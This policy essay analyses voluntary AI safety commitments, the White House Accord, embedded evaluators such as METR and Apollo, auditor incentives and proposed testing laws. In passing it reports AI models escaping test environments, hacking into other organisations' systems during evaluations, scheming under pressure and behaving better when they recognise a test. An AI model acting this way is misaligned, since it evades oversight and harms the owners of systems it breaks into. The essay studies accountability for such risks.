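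Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to the sharpest dispute over the Seoul commitments. Google made the model available to everyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page model card followed three weeks later and a longer report in late June. One expert on AI governance called the card "meager". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), accusing Google of breaking its promise to explain how outsiders had helped to assess the model.

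Google denied going back on its commitments, telling Fortune in April that any such suggestion was "inaccurate". Its executive in charge of Gemini said there was no model card because the release was experimental, according to a timeline by PauseAI. In August a spokesperson told Nolan that Google was fulfilling its commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that UK AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5. However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

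The Seoul text is too vague to settle whether Google broke its promise. It tells companies to assess a model before "deploying" it but doesn't specify whether releasing a free experimental version counts, and it sets no date for telling the public about outside testers. Google can therefore say that it kept the promise late. This defence is weak in practice, because people can misuse an experimental version as easily as a final one. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and say who tested each model and when.

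Other signatories also limited their reporting. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to customers without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". That was a reasonable reading of the Seoul text, which covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, because OpenAI already had stronger models on sale.

### The White House Accord

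President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments but did not sign the accord.

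The Accord asks for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
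2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

If a model escapes from a test environment and reaches the internet, the monitoring should raise an alarm, and the internal team should find out why the barrier failed. The auditor should later check that the new barrier works, and if it doesn't, the directors should ask the managers why. Infosecurity Magazine links the wording on hacking to a series of real incidents like this, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems during evaluations.

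Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The main additions are the direct line to the board and the audit of a company's controls, since earlier promises mostly concerned tests of the model itself. Banks and public companies have long worked this way, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The idea is that managers shouldn't be the only people who decide whether their own controls work.

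According to the same analysis, the Accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't define an independent auditor, say what the auditor must test, or require anyone to publish the results. The government has no part in choosing the auditors, so companies will pick and pay their own.

The Accord's wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a writer whose team negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The writer notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike out both words. The only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly to set standards. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the Accord also says that each company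 is "committed to doing this", but it would be hard to show that a company had broken a commitment worded this way.

### The dates that the companies agreed in December

The Accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

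| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Put some of its own staff in charge of checking that its models are safe |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

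The Accord now has dates, which makes it much easier to check than it was in September. It is simple to check whether a company has an auditor on December 31. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, and an auditor may end up checking only whether the company meets them. The commitment to a board review is weaker still, because the companies "will aim" to hold it, in the White House wording quoted by Reuters.

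The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. The public will learn about the rest if the companies or the White House choose to disclose it. The Force has become a supervisor of sorts, since one of its working groups deals with the Accord, but it can't fine anyone and the promises remain voluntary.

### The argument over self-policing

Trump argues that the companies have enough at stake to behave well. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're really going to be policing each other." He called the Accord "morally binding" and, in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". House Speaker Mike Johnson more modestly described it as a statement of principles that sets expectations for the industry. Both positions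 reflect a wish not to slow American companies down. Trump said the same day that he would never stifle the technology's growth, and described AI as a race with China that has no second place.

The argument that companies can police each other has some merit. A company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and investors, and engineers at rival firms are among the few people who would recognise a weak control. But a company that exposed a rival's failure would also strengthen the case for regulating the whole industry. It would first have to know about the failure, and the Accord doesn't oblige anyone to share audit results.

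Among the signatories, Zuckerberg defended the Accord most warmly. He wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to controls and several layers of audits, and that this should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei was more guarded and said that ways to deal with the risks were still under discussion.

Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for a law requiring transparency and outside audits from all American frontier developers, and for slower development until safeguards caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed and promised to let in permanent outside evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. So the heads of three of the six companies had publicly backed something stronger than what their companies signed. They may have thought that a voluntary audit was better than none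 while Congress had passed no such law, and signing had little downside for them.

Critics thought the Accord asked too little of the companies. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" because firms can define safety on their own terms. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that the companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

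The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, read the Accord as an agreement not to be regulated. The text doesn't support that reading, since it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, but Trump's remarks that day support it better.

Mondaq's analysis makes the best case for the Accord by treating it as a draft of a future law. A legal duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. If Congress wrote such a duty into law, the six companies could hardly object to the principle.

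### When voluntary promises hold

A company is more likely to keep a voluntary promise when the wording is precise enough that people can agree on whether the company has broken it, and when somebody monitors the company. It also helps if breaking the promise has consequences for the company, and if the company believes that failure may lead to a law it would like less.

Wang and colleagues recommend the first two, along with promises tailored to what each company does, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that builds no models to guard model weights. They suggest that, six months after signing, each company publish a report on what it has done. The CFIUS agreements go further, because by law they must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them.

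| Promise | Precise wording | Monitor | Cost of breaking it | Threat of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Mostly vague | None official; researchers scored public documents | Bad publicity | Some under Biden, little since January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Clear on publishing a framework by a date, vague on when to report on a model | None official; METR lists the frameworks | Bad publicity, as Google found | Real in the EU, where the AI Act has similar duties; weak elsewhere |
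| New Delhi commitments (2026) | Vague | None known | Almost none | Almost none |
| White House Accord (2026) | Vague in September, clearer since the December dates | The Super Intelligence Force, without legal powers, and auditors that the companies hire | Bad publicity, and perhaps trouble with the administration | Weak: the text mentions a law, but Trump opposes new restrictions |

None of the four promises meets all the conditions. The results fit the table fairly well. Most companies at Seoul published a framework, which the text clearly required by a certain date, but companies made excuses about the vaguer duty to report on each model. These are only a handful of cases, though, and the companies that kept their promises were often the ones that already wanted to do what they had promised.

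The Accord's signatories have one reason to take it seriously that the table doesn't fully capture. In June the administration put export controls on Anthropic's models without a law written for that purpose, so a company might not want to be the only one without an auditor in January. But the threat is to companies that annoy the White House, and a company that quietly passes a weak audit may never do that.

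Ordinary consumer law could also give the promises some force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has brought cases over broken privacy promises. Its head, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Force and attended the December meeting. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the commission could in principle treat that as deception. Such a case would need a specific, false public claim, and a company that publishes only what the Accord requires will have made few specific claims.

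## Can private auditors do the checking?

Private auditors can do some of the checking. Since October 2026 Anthropic has let a team of them work inside the company, where they can study records that UK AISI's researchers don't see. OpenAI agreed to a similar but narrower arrangement in November. But the companies choose these auditors, set the limits of their access and can remove evidence from their reports. Economists studied a similar arrangement in India, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and found that the auditors reported most of the plants that exceeded pollution limits as compliant. The auditors reported far more honestly when the plants no longer chose and paid them.

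### What outside evaluators do

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It estimates the longest tasks a model can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and assesses whether models might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues a goal its developer doesn't want. In December 2024 it tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when testers strongly nudged them towards a goal, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

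OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of how well the model could deceive, hack and plan laboratory work, among other things. Like government testers, these groups can't stop a release.

Private evaluators differ from government testers mainly in that they usually lack classified information about weapons and attackers. But they have begun to examine the companies as well as the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that these companies' staff use internally might act against their developers. Testing the models alone can't settle that, because the danger also depends on which systems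 the agents can reach and who is watching them.

### Who may redact, delay or veto

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They can observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In the White House Accord, both companies also promised outside audits.

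In the negotiations that followed, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

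On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it.

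Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also wants a middle tier of evaluators, who would see less than METR but could publish without approval.

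OpenAI signed up four assessors, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. It can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The terms at the two companies differ a good deal from one evaluator to the next:

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with the exceptions above | Narrow redactions, no veto |
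| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, over four months | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
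| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars its six staff from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. This right doesn't make the missing evidence public, but it lets Apollo tell readers that something is missing.

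None of the four jobs at OpenAI comes with employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original idea.

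OpenAI's staff may also hesitate to speak freely. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on an outside investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give colleagues who notice a problem a reason to avoid the assessors.

### Can an evaluator publish bad news?

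METR published a critical review of Anthropic five days after the company announced the new terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent a disaster. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

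The review was unflattering, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. Anthropic let METR publish it without redactions, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the review isn't a test of the October terms, because Anthropic had engaged the three reviewers earlier and they worked only from the company's internal risk report. It is also hard to judge the veto from published reviews, since the public might never hear of one that Anthropic blocked.

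In an earlier example, from May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since.

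In November, METR reported on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after spending about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as a year before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The timing must have been inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

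This time Anthropic used its power to redact, removing most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up too. He also described this work as separate from the embedded scheme, so the narrower redaction rules have not yet had a real test.

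The second reason for the redactions is serious, because a published recipe for faster progress could increase the risk that METR was studying. The evaluators still told the public something it would not otherwise have learned. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two in its public report, but called it plausible in the private version that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

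### When the audited company chooses and pays

Anthropic thinks an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in September, does not fit that rule well. The consulting firm Accenture will do the work through its AI business, Faculty, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said in the announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that no such system exists yet.

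METR avoids the problem of fees by taking donations and no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access.

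The need for access can influence a report even when nobody pays for it. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

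An auditor that cares only about money may have reason to hide a serious flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $10 million. If it reports a serious flaw, there is a 60% chance that the developer will replace the auditor, which is an expected loss of $6 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come out anyway and cost the auditor $30 million in damages and lost clients, which is an expected loss of $3 million.

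The chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% before an auditor earned more by reporting the flaw. Most auditors care about more than money, and some would report it at a loss, but a company that can choose its auditor can look for one that won't. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse, because an evaluator that loses one could lose much of its income or, in METR's case, much of what it studies.

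### What happened in Gujarat

The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this problem in factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since a 1996 court order, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator.

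The experiment covered 473 plants and ran in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of the plants under new rules and kept the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants couldn't choose their own. Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool, and technical staff returned to some plants, chosen at random, to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

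Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

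The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee or the repeated measurements. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Gujarat had a legal limit for soot and an agreed way to measure it, so a second measurement could expose a false reading. An evaluator who rates a model's risk as "low" is making a judgement, and a second evaluator might honestly disagree. False reports would probably be harder to detect in AI, which is a reason to worry more about who pays the evaluators.

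### Four ways to change the incentives

*Licensed verification bodies.* Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. The government would set the required results and revoke the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver them. The threat of losing a licence would add to the $30 million that a silent auditor stands to lose in the calculation above. Licensing would also settle who counts as an auditor, which the Accord leaves open. But if companies can choose among the licensed regulators, the lenient ones could win the most customers. Something like this happened with credit rating agencies, which were officially recognised in the United States, were paid by the firms whose securities they rated, and gave top grades to mortgage securities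 that collapsed in 2008.

Under random assignment, a developer can't choose its next auditor, so an auditor no longer loses the contract by writing a bad report, and the $6 million falls close to zero. This was feasible in Gujarat because many firms could measure soot. Very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise. SecureBio works on biology and Apollo on scheming, so a lottery for biology testing might have only one qualified entrant. Embedded evaluators also need months to learn a company's systems, and developers already worry about people who have worked at a rival. A lottery every few years, with a cooling-off period between companies, would be more realistic than one for every model.

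Developers could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and an independent board could hire the evaluators. The United States has a similar arrangement for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded mostly by a compulsory fee on those companies. Anthropic prefers pooled funding, which suggests that at least one developer would not oppose this. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because a developer that paid voluntarily could threaten to leave after a bad report, which would again give it leverage over its evaluators. The Code of Practice already requires its signatories to seek outside evaluators for some models, but the companies choose whom to appoint.

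*Federally funded research centres* are private organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon make some of them third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409. At present the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for income and have no stake in the result. Federal agencies with security clearances would still make the final decision.

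The proposal copies this division of labour from FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, and improves on it in one respect, because cloud companies pay their own FedRAMP assessors. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. The proposal's weakness is political, because a centre that depends on the Pentagon is well protected from Anthropic's influence, but Anthropic would have reason to doubt its neutrality while the company is in a dispute with the Pentagon. The proposal also covers only the hacking test, not a company's internal controls, so it wouldn't replace METR's work.

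These remedies do little to expose false reports, which was the purpose of the repeated measurements in Gujarat. In the invented example, if a second team re-examined one audit in five and always found the flaw, the chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 28% and the expected cost of silence would reach $8.4 million. The auditor would then be better off financially reporting the flaw, even if the developer still chose and paid the auditor.

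### What governments can do that private firms can't

Governments control security clearances, so a private evaluator can see classified information only if officials allow it. This matters a lot for tests of nuclear and biological risk. It matters much less for scheming or a company's internal controls, the subjects METR and Apollo have mostly worked on, because most of the evidence is in the company's own files.

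A government can also force a company to answer. CAISI and UK AISI don't have that power today, but other public bodies do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order the company to hand over records. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to notice for themselves that transcripts were missing and then ask for them. Bills that would require outside audits would give private evaluators some of this power, but only because the state would enforce the requirement.

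The case for private evaluators rests mostly on speed and staffing. METR's team was working at Anthropic within five weeks of Amodei's promise, while CAISI has had no permanent director since July. Private bodies can also offer higher pay and hire without waiting for Congress. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or 40 times what Congress gives CAISI. But half of that money would come from the company being evaluated and half from a firm that does business with it.

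David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has a more basic objection and calls such assessments "pseudoscience". He has a point. There is no agreed standard for judging from test results that risk is low, METR's staff disagreed about parts of the November assessment, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. But pseudoscientists tend to hide their errors, whereas METR published its internal disagreements and caught Anthropic miscounting a survey. Companies also assess their own models with much the same methods, so if the methods are worthless, so are the companies' assurances that their models are safe. The objection is therefore a poor argument for letting companies check themselves.

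Government testers could be useful even with fewer people than the private evaluators have. The checkers in Gujarat repeated only a sample of the measurements, and a centre of about 30 people could likewise repeat a sample of private evaluations. But to repeat an evaluation, CAISI would need the same version of the model and the same internal records that the private evaluator used, and no developer is publicly known to have promised it both.

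## Should government testing be required by law?

The law should probably require government testing for the few most capable models and for dangers that only a government can test for properly, such as help with weapons. Most arguments against such a requirement are really about how to write it. The main American bill for government testing has a serious flaw, because it would let a company release its model if the testers ran out of time.

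No American law currently requires government testing of AI models. China requires companies to undergo a government test before they offer a chatbot to the public, though officials there look mostly for political content. The EU has been able to demand a test since August 2026, but companies can release a model without waiting for one.

### What existing laws require

Existing laws can impose three duties on AI companies. A company may have to tell the public how it handles dangers, report events such as accidents to officials, or let officials, or experts chosen by them, test its model. Only testing gives officials evidence that the company didn't produce itself.

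| Law | Publish | Report | Submit to a government test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | New models above a computing threshold, serious incidents, and documents on request | Yes, if the AI Office demands it |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Safety incidents | No |
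| China's generative AI rules | The service's filing number | A security assessment, filed with the regulator | Yes, before a public launch |

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model or appoint independent experts to test it if the documents don't settle whether the company complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or for deeper access, including to the source code. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

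The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the companies' duties began. Four months is too short to show how strictly it will enforce the rules. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market before August 2025 comply. The AI Office doesn't have to test new models, but it should hear about them early, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 computing operations.

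California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom added to the law by signing two of a group of bills on independent evaluation, auditor standards and related subjects, and by ordering officials to look into an AI "kill switch". Illinois passed its own frontier law in July, with disclosure duties that begin in January 2027.

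New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law drops the ban and mostly follows California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

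China's rules, in force since August 2023, cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values". The company tests the model on at least 1,000 of the questions, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials then put their own questions to the model, many of them about politics. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

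The Chinese system is good evidence that a government can require tests of hundreds of services before release and still have a competitive industry, but much weaker evidence that such tests catch dangerous abilities. It is easier to set a pass mark for acceptable answers than for hacking skill, and the rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

### What Congress has in front of it

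American lawmakers disagree about whether officials should do the testing at all. The main proposals stood like this in early December 2026:

| Proposal | Who tests | What triggers a test | Time limit | Power to block | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (introduced 10 November) | The NSA | First release of a covered model, or release after a substantial change | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline | No override reported |
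| FRONTIER Act (introduced 23 July) | Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | The developer's size; a report at least every six months, or when Commerce orders one | None before release | Commerce can suspend a model for up to 45 days, then for 90 days at a time | Overrides state duties on AI developers to disclose, accept audits and report incidents |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Licensed private auditors; CAISI could also evaluate systems | The developer's size; an audit every six months | None before release | None reported | Overrides laws on how companies develop models, for three years |
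| Senate duty-of-care draft (no text published) | In dispute | The most advanced capabilities | Not known | Yes, and the company could challenge it in court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Senator Cantwell's principles (October) | Government and outside testers | Continuous testing of models under NIST standards | None | Undecided | No position given |
| Anthropic's draft bill (autumn) | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | The developer's size; regular reviews | None reported | Only a federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

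Of these, only the American AI Security Act makes a government test a condition of release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsor the bill. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill would help less with models that deceive their developers or escape their control, because clearances matter less for testing those risks.

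An earlier bill in the U.S. Senate, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is stricter. It would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size:

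1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model at release and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
2. A company that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
3. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, it must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

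The bill does not provide for government testing before release, but it lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. A provisional order requires only a preliminary judgement, while a final order requires written findings. A company that violates either could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

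Obernolte and Trahan first put these rules in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year, ten times what it gets now, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for different committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act contains the safety rules but no money for government tests.

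In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune has been negotiating with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Drawing on Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators were stuck on who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has talked about "independent judges".

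Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has a sensible approach to this dispute. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that the choice of tester should depend on the danger. Testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private group might be better at judging whether agents deceive their operators. This matches the respective strengths of the NSA and METR. But Cantwell has published only principles, and her staff haven't settled how to enforce them.

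### What the companies' own proposals would cost them

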